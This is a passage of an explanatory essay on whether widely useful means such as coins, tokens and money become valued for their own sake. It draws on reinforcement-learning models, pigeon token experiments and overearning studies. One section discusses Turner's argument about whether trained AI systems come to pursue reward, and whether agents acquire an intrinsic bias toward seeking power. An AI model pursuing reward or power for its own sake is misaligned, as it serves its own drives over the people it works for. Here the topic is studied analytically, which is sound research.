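One method, temporal-difference learning, keeps a value estimate for every state, which is a stored prediction of how much reward will follow from it. After each step, the learner compares its estimate for the state it has just left with what it has since found out, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new information:

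new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the learner left, s′ is the state it reached, and r is any reward it got on the way. The discount rate γ works as it did in the formula for power, and α sets how large each correction is. If bread is worth 1, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and both estimates start at zero, they develop like this:

| Trip | Estimate for having the coin | Estimate for being in the shop |
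|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| After many trips | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The first trip does not change the learner's value estimate for the coin, because the learner does not yet expect anything from the shop when it walks in. From the second trip on, the learner raises the coin's value based on its estimate for the shop, never directly from the bread.

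The same delay occurs when the reward stops. If the baker runs out of flour for good, the next trip halves the shop's estimate but leaves the coin's at 0.90, because the learner updated the coin's estimate before it saw the empty shelves. The coin's estimate falls to 0.68 on the following trip.

Policy-gradient training, which developers often use for large AI systems, can work without value estimates. The learner has a policy, a set of adjustable numbers (weights) that determine the probability of each possible action in a given situation. When an attempt ends in reward, the training algorithm changes the weights to make the actions in that attempt more likely. Suppose a learner picks up a coin half the time, a single weight controls this probability through the standard logistic curve, and the step size is 1. If the learner picks up the coin and the attempt earns a reward of 1, the probability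 rises to 62%. A second such attempt raises it to 71%.

The algorithm strengthens the actions that came before a reward, whether or not they helped. If the learner happened to turn in a circle before it picked up the coin, it will turn in circles more often too. This usually corrects itself over many attempts, because most versions compare each reward with the average and weaken whatever came before a poor result. Circles come before failures as often as before successes, so the strengthening and weakening cancel out, while picking up the coin is strengthened overall.

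Suppose the learner trains on many tasks, and needs a coin for bread in one, a bus ride in another and a haircut in a third. Picking up the coin helps in all three, while asking for a loaf helps only in the first. If the same weights control coin-collecting everywhere, reward in each task strengthens it. This is the simplest mechanism for the breadth hypothesis, but it works only if the tasks share those weights.

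### Stored values and planning

A learner can also work out what a means is worth each time it needs to know. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) compares this approach with relying on stored values. A planner keeps a model of what leads to what and how good each outcome is. When the bakery closes, the planner changes one entry in its model, and the coin loses its value at once. A learner that relies on stored values has to find out by experience, as in the example above. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial, likewise describes such learners as choosing by past reward, whatever their current needs.

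In Rigoli's kitchen example, a planner works out each time, from the value of the chocolate, that opening the fridge is worth 9. Another learner stores only the 9, with no record that it came from chocolate. When that learner stops liking chocolate, it can't tell the 9 apart from a value the fridge has in itself.

People seem to use both stored values and planning. In a task that Kool and colleagues describe, a participant chooses between two spaceships, each of which flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. The participant then picks an alien on that planet, who may hand over treasure worth real money. Suppose the first spaceship makes its rare trip to the second planet and the participant gets treasure. Someone who relies on stored values will take the first spaceship again, because that choice was just rewarded. A planner will switch to the second spaceship,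 because it usually goes to the planet where the treasure was. Participants' choices show a mixture of the two.

This mixture may help explain why Rescorla's animals stopped reacting to the light once the food it signalled lost its value, but kept reacting to the tone they had learned about through the light. With stored values alone, they should have kept reacting to both. The animals apparently expected food after the light, but valued the tone without connecting it to food.

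### A small model of breadth

Being useful in many situations can affect how much a learner values a means only if experiences in those situations change the same stored value. If a learner keeps a table with a separate entry for coins in each town, what it learns in ten towns doesn't change its entry for the eleventh.

The simplest learner of this kind has one weight for the resource and one for each situation, and predicts its reward by adding the resource's weight to the current situation's weight. All the weights start at zero. After each experience, the learner multiplies its prediction error by α and adds the result to both weights. The resource gives a reward of 1 in n situations and 0 in m others. This model and the results that follow are this reference's own calculation.

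Every correction changes the resource's weight, R, by exactly as much as it changes the weight of the current situation. R is therefore always the sum of all the situation weights. Once the learner has stopped making errors, R plus the situation's weight is 1 in each of the n useful situations and 0 in each of the m useless ones. Adding up these n + m equations gives

(n + m) × R + (sum of the situation weights) = n

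Since that sum is R itself, (1 + n + m) × R = n, and so

R = n / (1 + n + m)

| Useful situations (n) | Useless situations (m) | Learned weight of the resource (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.10 |

If the resource is useful in only one situation, the learner has no data to separate the effect of the resource from that of the situation, so it gives half the credit to each. If the resource is useful in ten situations, it is the only thing the rewards have in common, and it gets nearly all the credit. A new situation has a weight of zero, so the learner's prediction of what the resource will be worth there is R.

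Variety of situations has this effect even when the number of rewards is the same. Suppose α is 0.1 and two learners each get ten rewards. The learner rewarded in only one situation ends up with a resource weight of 0.45, while the learner rewarded in ten different situations ends up with 0.65. More practice in that one situation would never raise the first learner's resource weight above 0.50.

But a resource that brings reward in only 10 situations out of 100 ends up with a weight of 0.10, well below the 0.50 of a resource that the learner has met in only one, useful situation. As the number of situations grows, R gets close to n / (n + m), the share of situations in which the resource brings reward. Useless situations lower the weight only if the learner had the resource in them. For example, someone who takes money only to the market never learns how little use it is on a mountain.

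The model also implies that the breadth hypothesis should be tested in new situations, because a broad resource has an advantage only there. In a familiar situation where the resource used to bring reward, the learner predicts 1 whether the resource has one use or ten, because the situation's own weight supplies whatever the resource's weight does not. If the resource then stops working there, the prediction falls at the same rate in both cases. An experimenter who tests animals in the box where they were trained might therefore find no effect even if the mechanism is real.

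Much of the effect disappears if the learner also visits each situation as often without the resource as with it, and gets nothing when the resource is absent. Even with a single useful situation, it then learns that the situation is worth 0 by itself and gives the resource the full weight of 1. With n useful and m useless situations, no set of weights fits every case, but the set with the smallest squared errors gives the resource a weight of exactly n / (n + m). The weight therefore depends on the share of situations in which the resource brings a reward, not on how many there are.

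This makes the model awkward to apply to money, since most people have been in a shop without any. A second or third use for money should add little to what they already learned from the first about the cause of their rewards.

### From a high estimate to an end

A weight of 0.91 is only a prediction that the resource will bring reward. Someone who thinks a restaurant is good will stop going once she learns the chef has left, because she never wanted the restaurant for itself. A high value estimate would have to pass the persistence test to work as an end.

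One reason value might pass to the means is that working out its usefulness afresh takes a lot of mental effort. Someone with three options at each of ten steps has 59,049 possible plans to compare. In one experiment that Kool and colleagues review, participants who had to keep two numbers in mind while playing a version of the spaceship game showed almost no sign of planning. In another, players planned more when the experimenters multiplied the rewards by five, but only in a version where planning earned them more. People seem to make the effort to plan when the reward justifies it.

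Learners can also plan a few steps ahead and rely on stored values for what comes after. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (2016) with a three-step game. Participants planned as far as the second step and relied on stored values for the third. Under time pressure, they relied on stored values for the second step as well. Someone looking for a better-paid job may do much the same. She compares employers, rewrites her CV and rehearses for interviews, but takes it for granted that a higher salary is good. She may never ask what she would do with the money, because her planning stops before that question.

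A learner can reasonably stop asking what a widely useful means is for. In the earlier example based on Skinner, a token for food is worth something 30% of the time, and a token for all five needs about 83% of the time. Suppose a token is worth 1 when a need it serves is pressing and 0 otherwise, and the learner stores the average. The stored value is then wrong by 0.42 on average for the food token and by 0.28 for the broad token. The learner therefore has more to gain from checking whether it needs the food token, and can often rely on the stored value of the broad one. Breadth therefore matters in a second way, which does not depend on shared weights.

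People may even choose their goals from stored values. Kool and colleagues point out that nobody could consider every possible goal. They give the example of a journalist who decides each day to get interviews out of habit, because that has been a good goal in the past, but has to plan from scratch how to reach a president or a political dissident.

Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris tested this idea in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), using modified versions of the spaceship game. Participants chose between two of four actions at a time. Each action usually led to a blue state or a red one, so the choice showed which colour the participant was aiming for. Occasionally, the game sent them to a green state instead, with the same low probability after every action.

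Suppose a participant takes action 1, which usually leads to blue, but lands on green and wins. A planner would learn nothing about blue, since any action could have led to green. Someone who stores values for actions would come to favor action 1 but not action 3, which also usually leads to blue. Across several experiments, the win made participants more likely to choose action 3. They had apparently credited the goal of reaching blue, though they had landed on green.

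This weakens the new-action test, because a habit of choosing a particular goal, unlike a habit of pressing a particular lever, can carry over to new actions as the learner plans new ways to reach the goal. The shopkeeper who sells his shop and teaches himself to trade shares may have kept the goal of making money simply because it was a good goal for forty years. Whether that makes money one of his ends is partly a matter of definition. He would pass both tests, and it is hard to name anything he would do differently if he loved money in some deeper sense.

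The experiment by Cushman and Morris doesn't establish that this happens with money, though. Blue was not useful for anything outside the game. Participants were also still being rewarded, so the experiment didn't test how long the value of a goal outlasts its rewards. A participant who wrongly suspected that aiming for blue affected the reward for green would also have behaved this way. The experiment does make it plausible that people store values for goals.

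*Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* reports that participants in another game adjusted flexibly to their environment when pursuing goals, but kept avoiding punishment whatever their current goals were. Avoiding punishment is worthwhile in nearly every situation, so this result fits the idea that people come to value a means for its own sake when it is useful in many situations. But punishment is also unpleasant in itself, so people have little need to learn to avoid it for its own sake.

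People sometimes act out of habit even when they know better. In his dissertation, *Habits of thought* (2022), Morris gives the example of people who take their usual route to work although they know it is closed for construction. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* models such cases by treating an action's overall value as a weighted average of its planned value and its stored value. A smoker who has decided to quit may still reach for the packet because the stored value of smoking is so high.

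The formula can be combined with the small model above. Suppose a learner knows that the resource is useless in a new situation, so its planned value there is 0. Planning counts for 70% of the decision and stored value for 30%, and picking up the resource carries a penalty of 0.2. If the stored value is 0.91, the learner values the resource at 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.27 and picks it up. If the stored value is 0.48, the learner values it at 0.14 and leaves it. The percentages are invented, but they show how a resource's usefulness in many other situations could lead a learner to pick it up even where it knows the resource is useless.

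### Does the learner come to want the reward?

The reward signal accompanies success more reliably than anything else does, because it comes in every task. If accompanying success in many situations were enough to make something an end, trained systems should want reward above all. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that policy-gradient training does not generally make systems want reward in this way.

In Turner's view, reward shapes a system without becoming its aim. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever was going on in the robot just before, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. The robot may later learn that the button changes it, but it has never been rewarded for trying to get the button pressed, so it has no tendency to press it. If it cares about putting away trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, since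 pressing the button would turn it into a robot that cares about the button.

If he is right, reward in many situations can strengthen only what the learner is already doing or thinking about. A learner that keeps picking up coins may come to value them, but it will learn to place little value on something that is merely present whenever it succeeds.

Turner limited his argument to policy-gradient methods, and he thinks an idealised agent that calculated which actions would bring the most reward would pursue reward. He has since withdrawn part of the argument. Before reinforcement begins, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about AI systems and rewards, so thoughts about getting reward may already be there to be strengthened. He now thinks a system that pursues reward for its own sake is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training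 to produce one spontaneously.

Two motives that lead to the same action also earn the same reward. One learner picks up a coin because it has worked out that bread costs a coin, and another picks up every coin it sees. Both get the bread, so training strengthens both motives. Turner makes this point about AI agents that acquire power to complete a task. Whether a means becomes an end therefore depends on which kind of motive the learner had when it was rewarded.

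Training on many tasks does not obviously favour a learner that values coins for themselves. Working out what a task requires helps in every task, whereas going for coins helps only in those that need one. If a learner can plan at all, varied training should strengthen its planning at least as much as its liking for coins, and more so if it loses reward in some tasks for wasting time on coins. The breadth hypothesis is most plausible for a learner whose planning is unreliable or takes a lot of computation, and which trains on tasks where a resource is nearly always useful.

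### When the weights stop changing

Developers usually stop changing an AI system's weights after training. In the small model, a learner that has met ten situations where the resource is useful and none where it is useless gives the resource a weight of 0.91. If it keeps learning, the weight drops to 0.48 after ten useless situations and to 0.10 after ninety. If its weights are frozen after training, it still predicts 0.91 in the hundredth useless situation. Animals eventually stop working for a cue that no longer brings food, as Rigoli says, but a frozen learner of this simple kind never will.

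Freezing a learner makes a mistaken value permanent without making it an end. The learner may be wrong about the resource and unable to learn otherwise, like Balleine's rats before they had tasted the food on a full stomach. The persistence test is therefore informative only if the frozen system can still use the information that the resource is useless. A language model can do this without any change to its weights, by reading the information in its instructions and acting on it.

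Frozen weights make a system easier to test because, unlike a rat, it learns nothing lasting from each trial. Experimenters can repeat a test a thousand times, and the last result will be as informative as the first, as long as each trial starts fresh.

### When the learner knows that the means is useless here

The learner in the small model can't recognise a useless situation until it has been there. Suppose each of the ten useless situations has a sign, and the learner has a weight for the sign. After training on these and ten useful situations, the resource's weight is 0.84, compared with 0.48 without the sign, and the sign's weight is −0.76. In a new situation with no sign, the learner expects 0.84 from the resource. If there is a sign, it expects 0.08 and will make little effort to get the resource, even if its weights can no longer change.

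A learner can value a resource highly in general and still treat it purely as a means, provided that signs in its training showed when the resource was useful and that those signs are still reliable in the test. It would wrongly pursue the resource in a new situation where the resource was useless for a reason that no sign had marked. It would then look to an observer as if the learner valued the resource as an end, although better information might correct its behavior.

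A learner that can plan may also correct its stored values without new experience. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto in which participants learned to prefer one of two opening moves. They then learned, separately, that the move they preferred led to the worse of two states. Their preference shifted towards the other move, even though they never played the whole sequence again before the test. The shift was larger after a brief rest, and smaller if they had done a distracting task while learning about the two states. One explanation is that people replay possible sequences in their heads when they have time, and update their stored values from what they imagine.

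If that is what happens, someone who learns that his money has become useless may want it less after he has had time to think about it, even if he never tries to spend it.

In a comment on Turner's post about intrinsic power-seeking, Gwern argues that every agent must at some level stop asking whether to do a thing and simply do it. Muscles contract when nerves signal them to, but the movement still serves some further purpose. A stored liking for resources might likewise just be how a sensible agent gets what it needs. This seems right as long as some other part of the agent can overrule the liking when it stops being useful. A reader in the discussion of *Intrinsic power seeking* suggested that the agent may still be biased towards seeking too much power, because seeking power has so often worked. If the bias is small, the agent will waste a little effort on things it does not need, and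 calling power one of its ends would be an exaggeration.

The effort of planning is also a weaker explanation of the most extreme cases. If people rely on stored values to save effort, they should think again when a lot is at stake, as the players did when the experimenters multiplied their rewards by five. Saving effort may explain why a man picks up a coin he has no use for, but it can't be the whole reason Skinner's miser may starve rather than part with his money, because the miser has every reason to think again.

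## What happens when experiments vary the number of ends a means serves?

Skinner's miser has used money for so many things over so many years that nobody could tell whether its range of uses made him love it. Tokens avoid this problem because the experimenter decides what each one buys. She can give one token a single use and another two, and see which the learner works harder for. She can also take the uses away and see whether the learner keeps working for the tokens.

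### Tokens for one good or for two

In the 1930s, the psychologist J. B. Wolfe taught chimpanzees at Yale to use poker chips as money. According to the magazine Natural History, he first gave them a machine that let them take one grape each time they lifted a handle. He then replaced the grapes with white chips, which they could later exchange for one grape each. The chimpanzees worked as readily for chips as for grapes, and lifted very heavy weights to get the chips. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe's work, along with a 1937 study by Cowles, as evidence that chimpanzees respond to a token much as they respond to food.

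DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*, describe how Wolfe also varied what the chips bought. Yellow chips bought water and black chips bought peanuts. Wolfe deprived three chimpanzees of food or water for 16 hours, switching between the two every two days, and all three generally chose the chips that bought what they lacked. They evidently wanted the chips as means. But Wolfe never offered a chip that bought both goods, and DeFulio and colleagues write that none of the dozens of later laboratory studies of tokens had filled this gap. Two 1966 experiments used a brief signal instead of a token and found only weak, short-lived effects.

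DeFulio and colleagues put six pigeons in a chamber with grain at one end and water at the other. The pigeons pecked one key to earn tokens, which were small lights on the wall, and a second key to exchange them. Green tokens could be exchanged for food, red tokens for water, and white tokens for either. In one experiment, the pigeons had as much grain as they liked at home but got nearly all their water in the chamber. In half of the rounds, they could earn tokens only at the water end, where they chose between red and white tokens that each took one peck to earn.

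Both kinds of token bought the same amount of water, and the pigeons hardly needed the food that a white token could also buy. Four of the six still tended to choose white. On average, the birds earned 3.65 white tokens for every red one, but the figure for individual birds ranged from 0.35 to 10.04, and DeFulio and colleagues urge caution about it. The token that also bought food was white for every bird, so a liking for white lights would have produced the same result. In another experiment, the same birds showed no consistent preference when every token took one peck to earn.

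The researchers then required more pecks per token. Hungry pigeons stopped earning single-use tokens altogether when each one took 25 pecks. With white tokens, it took requirements of up to 100 pecks to produce a similar drop. DeFulio and colleagues consider these results their strongest evidence that the white tokens worked as generalised reinforcers.

However, the comparison was uneven. When green tokens took many pecks to earn, a hungry pigeon could earn a white one with a single peck at either end of the chamber. When white tokens took many pecks, green ones took few but were available only at the food end. In the rounds at the water end, white tokens were then the pigeon's only way of getting food, so it had a good reason to peck more for them even if it cared only about grain.

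Tan and Hackenberg (2015), in *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, compared the same three kinds of token with six inexperienced pigeons. They first raised the number of pecks required for a token from one session to the next, on a scale from 1 to 1,500, and found the requirement beyond which the number of tokens earned fell faster than the requirement rose. Because pigeons take food far more often than water, the researchers adjusted this figure to show how many pecks a bird would make for one hundredth of what it had earned at the lowest requirement. Next, they raised the requirement after every token until the bird gave up. Last, they offered the tokens in pairs.

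| | Food token | Token for either | Water token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price beyond which purchases shrank faster than the price rose (adjusted pecks) | 331 | 215 | 99 |
| Last price the bird paid when the price rose after every token (pecks) | 280 | 207 | 214 |
| Choice between pairs | Preferred to both others | Preferred to the water token only | Preferred to neither |

The differences in the last price paid are small enough to be due to chance. On the other two measures, the broad token came between the two narrow ones. This seems odd at first, because a token for either good can buy everything a food token can. By Tarsney's argument about means that only add options, no pigeon should have preferred the food token.

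Part of the explanation is that the broad token needed one more peck, because the bird had to choose between food and water after earning it. At the lowest peck requirement, that made three pecks instead of two. At a requirement of 90, it made 92 instead of 91, which can hardly have mattered. The pigeons' purchases are more revealing. They spent most of their broad tokens on water when the alternative was food tokens, and on food when the alternative was water tokens. So a pigeon choosing between food tokens and broad ones was mostly choosing between food and water, and it wanted food more often.

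If the pigeons had also valued the token for its range of uses, they might have chosen it more often than their need for food and water required. Tan and Hackenberg's results show no sign of this, although a small extra preference would be hard to detect with six birds. Traxler's master's thesis, *Evaluation of Generalized and Specific Token Reinforcement* (2018), is more favourable to Skinner. Traxler found that tokens became more valuable as they became more general, both in choices between pairs and in a task that required more and more work for each token. But a learner that wanted tokens only for what they could be exchanged for would also work harder for one with more uses, because it is a better means.

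### Tokens for a pigeon that has had enough

Skinner argued that a generalised reinforcer keeps working because the learner is likely to lack at least one of the things that go with it. DeFulio and colleagues' study supports this. Thirsty pigeons spent their white tokens mainly on water, and hungry ones spent theirs almost entirely on food. A hungry bird that has drunk its fill therefore still has a use for a white token, but little use for a water token. Hackenberg (2018), in *Token reinforcement*, accordingly told an autism conference that generalised reinforcers are "less prone to satiation effects".

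A means that serves several ends also protects a learner when one of those ends becomes harder to reach. Andrade and Hackenberg (2017), in *Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons*, tested four of DeFulio and colleagues' birds in sessions that supplied all their food and water. Every token took five pecks to earn at first. The researchers then raised the requirement to 50 pecks (100 for one bird) for every token at one end of the chamber. Most of the pigeons switched to earning white tokens at the other end, where the requirement was still five pecks, and walked across to spend them on the good that had become harder to earn. Their intake of food and water was 77% of its earlier level.

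This shows why a broad means is useful, but a bird that uses tokens so sensibly may want them only as means. A bird that lacks neither food nor water is a more informative case, like the person in the earlier example who has a token for five needs, none of them pressing.

Andrade and Hackenberg created this case by making food and water freely available outside the sessions. The birds' earnings fell 81%, from 236 tokens per session to 44. Three birds still favoured white tokens, and the fourth still favoured tokens that bought only food. If white tokens had an appeal of their own, their share should have grown as food and water became less important. Andrade and Hackenberg report only that the earlier preferences persisted, though with four pigeons they could easily have missed a modest shift.

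The 44 tokens are also weak evidence that the birds valued tokens for their own sake. The tokens could still be exchanged for grain, and 93% of them came from the food end. A pigeon that isn't hungry may still eat a little when grain is available.

Andrade and Hackenberg also describe an earlier experiment by Lubinski and Thompson that seems more encouraging. A flashing light that had been paired with both food and water kept animals performing a learned task, although they were neither hungry nor thirsty. But each test was a single session of five trials, and a learned reward could easily last that long and still lose its effect within a week.

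### Tokens that buy nothing

Andrade and Hackenberg also ran something close to the persistence test. The pigeons could still earn tokens for five pecks each, but when they tried to spend one, the light went out, a beep sounded and nothing else happened. The researchers ran this once when food and water were freely available at home, and once when the birds normally depended on the sessions for all their food and water, in which case they fed the birds afterwards. Each bird had earned thousands of tokens by then, but all four cut back to low levels within a few sessions.

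In another condition, the researchers stopped lighting the tokens but let the same pecks lead to food and water as before. The pigeons kept pecking at 78% of the previous rate, whereas they soon stopped when pecking earned only the lights. Andrade and Hackenberg point out that other lights in the chamber still signalled that food was coming, and may have partly replaced the tokens. Even so, it is hard to believe that these birds had come to want the tokens for their own sake.

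The result counts against Skinner's claim that generalised reinforcers eventually work without the basic rewards behind them, at least for tokens with two uses. It doesn't show whether a broad token lasts longer than a narrow one, which is what the breadth hypothesis is about, because Andrade and Hackenberg do not report how quickly the birds gave up each kind. There is one faint hint in the number of sessions the birds took to settle down. In the condition where they normally depended on the sessions, the three that favoured white tokens took 11, 7 and 8, and the one that favoured narrow tokens took 6. When food and water were free, all four took 6. Since only one bird favoured narrow tokens, the difference could easily be chance.

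The small model of breadth described earlier suggests that such an experiment could miss a real effect. In the model, a resource that is useful in two situations has a weight of only 0.67, compared with 0.91 for one that is useful in ten. The researchers also tested the pigeons in the chamber where they had always earned their tokens, and the model predicts no difference between broad and narrow tokens there.

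A better experiment would train some birds with tokens that buy one thing and others with tokens that buy ten different things, and give both groups the same number of purchases. It would then offer the tokens in an unfamiliar chamber where they buy nothing, and require a new action to earn them, since the birds might peck the old key out of habit.

The existing results are evidence against a stronger claim, that a second use is enough to turn a means into an end. In the experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, a food was made unpleasant, and rats still learned a new action to get a cue that had been paired only with that food. A cue with one use seems to have kept its value better than a token with two. But Parkinson and colleagues spoiled the food, whereas Andrade and Hackenberg let the birds find out repeatedly that the token led to nothing, which destroys a learned reward much more thoroughly.

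Programmes that pay people in tokens might seem to offer better evidence, because their tokens have many more uses. Hackenberg describes one that Ayllon and Azrin reported in 1965, in which psychiatric patients earned tokens for work and self-care and exchanged them for cigarettes, snacks or passes to leave the site. ABAI's *Token Reinforcement* says that patients' work and self-care mostly improved a great deal, and that the improvement depended on earning tokens. Thrailkill's 2013 dissertation, *Token Reinforcement and Resistance to Change*, says that the gains from such programmes commonly fade once they stop.

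But stopping the tokens only tests whether patients have come to value work such as making their beds for its own sake, and apparently most have not. To test whether patients have come to want the tokens themselves, staff would have to keep rewarding the work with tokens after closing the shop for good.

### When people enjoy the means

One theory of how an activity becomes its own end implies that this is less likely when the activity has several uses. *A Structural Model of Intrinsic Motivation* (Kruglanski, Fishbach, Woolley and colleagues, 2018) proposes that people do an activity for its own sake to the degree that it has fused with its goal in their minds, so that doing the activity feels like attaining the goal. For a man who jogs to lose weight, the two are separate, because any weight loss comes a month or two after the run. If he goes for a walk to enjoy the evening air, he attains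 his goal as he walks.

Kruglanski and colleagues name four causes of this fusion between an activity and its goal: the two have often occurred together, the goal follows the activity quickly, the activity resembles the goal, or the link between them is unique. Skinner would have agreed about the first two.

The idea that a unique link helps contradicts the breadth hypothesis. Suppose one woman bakes only to please her children, while another bakes to please hers, to save money and to have something to sell at the market. If they bake equally often and equally well, the theory implies that the first is more likely to come to bake for its own sake.

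Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski (2007), in *The Dilution Model*, had already found that increasing the number of goals a means could serve made people think it less effective for each one. In one experiment, participants who had used the laser pointer built into a pen were also less likely to choose that pen when they only needed something to write with. In their explanation, each added goal weakens the association between the means and its other goals, and people judge how well something works partly by the strength of that association.

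A more mundane explanation is that people have learned to distrust things that do many jobs. A sofa bed is often a poor sofa and a poor bed, so someone who has slept on one may reasonably guess that a pen with a laser in it writes poorly. If this is part of the reason, the effect is less relevant to money, since people don't expect a £10 note to buy less bread because cinemas also accept it.

A means can seem worse for each of its uses and still be more worth having, so the dilution experiments may not contradict the finding that some pigeons preferred the broader token. Take the earlier example of five needs that each arise 30% of the time. Suppose a woman thinks a tool made for one of them has a 90% chance of working, and a tool for all five has a 50% chance of working for any one of them. Whenever she has that one need in mind, she will choose the narrow tool. But if she can carry only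 one tool, the narrow one will help on 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of occasions, and the broad one on about 0.83 × 0.5 = 42%. She should carry the broad tool unless she thinks its chance of working is below about 32%.

The two bodies of work also measure different things. Pecks show how hard a pigeon will work for a token, while Kruglanski and colleagues want to explain why people enjoy what they are doing. Someone may work sixty hours a week for money and dislike every hour. A reward that serves more ends could make people work harder without making the work more pleasant, and in that case both sets of results would be right.

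The two accounts do conflict over what happens when the uses end. Suppose Anna and Ben, from the earlier example, had spent vouchers instead of coins, Anna on ten kinds of thing equally and Ben almost entirely on bread. The vouchers then expire, and both know it. On Skinner's account, Anna should go on collecting them for longer, because hers have gone with more kinds of reward. On the fusion account, Ben should still like collecting them more than Anna does, because he has connected his almost entirely with bread, and has done so 91 times, while Anna has connected hers with each of ten things only ten times. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison. A test would need to count the vouchers each person collects and also ask how much they enjoy collecting them, since the two results might differ.

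The fusion theory's prediction about money depends on what counts as one goal. If every purchase is a separate goal, money serves thousands of them and should be among the last things to become an end. But Simmel thought that the owner of money enjoys the power to choose, and some people think of their savings simply as safety or freedom. Such a person has connected money with a single goal that few other things serve as well, and money serves that goal only because it can buy almost anything. Being useful for so many things could then help turn money into an end for people who have an idea of what all its uses have in common. A pigeon presumably has no such idea about a white light, so the light would remain a way of getting sometimes grain and sometimes water.

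## Do people want money, knowledge and power beyond their use?

Andrade and Hackenberg's pigeons gave up on their tokens within a few sessions of finding that the tokens bought nothing. The pigeons may be a poor guide to people, who handle money for most of their lives and know what it is for. Working hours seem to be evidence of this. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would let people work far fewer hours a century later. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You’re Working Too Hard* (2013), output per hour more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, but the average American working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790, or about 9%.

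These figures are very weak evidence that people want money for its own sake. People in 2012 wanted things that nobody could buy in 1950, and someone who already has all she wants may be saving for retirement, an emergency or her children. Experimenters can't remove those reasons from a real worker's life, but they can design a small job in which the reasons don't apply.

### Earning more than one can use

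In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) invented such a job and paid people in chocolate. Each participant sat at a computer listening to piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with a brief noise like the sawing of wood, which stood in for unpleasant work. "High earners" got a chocolate for every 20 presses, and "low earners" got one for every 120. Afterwards, participants could eat the chocolates they had earned but, as the researchers had told them at the start, could not take any home.

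High earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3 of them, while low earners earned 2.5. Multiplying these averages by the number of presses needed for each chocolate gives about 214 presses for a high earner and 300 for a low earner, so people who earned six times as much per press did only about 30% less work. The researchers conclude that people tend to work until they are tired, whether or not they already have enough, which they call "mindless accumulation".

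This is close to a persistence test. Most high earners had no use for a seventh chocolate, and they knew that any leftovers would stay in the room. But a second experiment, also described by Chicago Booth Review, makes it unlikely that they had come to want chocolates for their own sake. This time participants earned jokes, and a computer showed them all their jokes within three minutes, so anyone who earned more had less time to read each one. The best number was 6.6 on average, or about 27 seconds per joke, but participants earned 11.3, or 16 seconds per joke. Those whom the researchers had first asked to think about how many jokes they wanted earned 6.9 and reported being significantly happier.

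The question cut the excess from 4.7 jokes to 0.3. If people had wanted many jokes for their own sake, it should have made little difference, because they could have decided that they wanted as many as possible. Most participants had apparently never considered how many they wanted, like the job seeker described earlier who never asks what a higher salary is for.

People may also have pressed the button because it was more interesting than sitting still. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* describes a version in which, when some participants had 12 chocolates, the researchers told them they had reached their limit. These participants listened to less noise and more music than those without a limit, and rated themselves as happier. This result is hard to explain if people enjoyed pressing the button.

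People may also earn too much as a precaution. *Overexertion of Effort under Working Time Autonomy and Feedback Provision* reports that laboratory participants who got no feedback on their performance worked well beyond what they needed to meet their targets. Participants in the chocolate experiment could not be sure how hungry they would be, so precaution might explain why someone who expected to eat four chocolates would earn six, but it is hard to see how it would explain earning eleven.

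The psychologist Andy Lattal, who studies reinforcement, was much harsher in Aubrey Daniels International's *Overearning?*. He argued that people do more of whatever they are reinforced for doing, so something must have reinforced the extra presses, and the researchers never found out what. He thought the study showed only that college students earned more chocolates than they ate. This is a fair objection to the word "mindless", but it doesn't rule out that the chocolates were an end. The growing number of chocolates may itself have been the reinforcement, in which case accumulating them was an end for these students, at least for a few minutes. If so, the effect of the question about jokes suggests it was a weak end.

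*When enough is not enough* (2020), by another research team, reports an experiment with 153 people in which greedier participants overearned more. In a follow-up survey of 297 people, greedy people did not seem to mind the work any less than others did, but they attached more importance to pursuing wealth. The team then ran another experiment at two points in time, with 185 participants at the first and 133 at the second. People overearned less the second time, so they seem to have learned from the first. They still overearned, though, and greedy people still did so more than others.

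This is the best support in these studies for the idea that some people want to accumulate things for their own sake, though it is indirect. A greedy participant may have come to love having more, or may be worse at noticing when he has enough. Asking him beforehand how many chocolates he wants would help separate the two. If he only fails to notice, the question should stop him from earning too many, as it nearly did for the people who earned jokes. If he loves having more, he will name a large number and earn it.

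Even a clear result would be about chocolate, which is useful for almost nothing except eating. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that he was not claiming the result applied directly to real life.

### Working for points

Points are more like money, because people can use them only by exchanging them. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2003) studied what happens when points come between people's work and their reward. They offered one group of students a choice between working six minutes for a tub of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a tub of pistachio. About three quarters chose vanilla, which is generally more popular and took less time to earn.

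A second group had the same choice, except that the six-minute job earned them 60 points and the seven-minute job earned them 100. Students could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, but needed 100 for pistachio. More than half chose the longer job and the pistachio. The points didn't change how long anyone had to work for either ice cream, but they made the seventh minute look much more rewarding, because it earned 40 points while each of the first six earned only 10.

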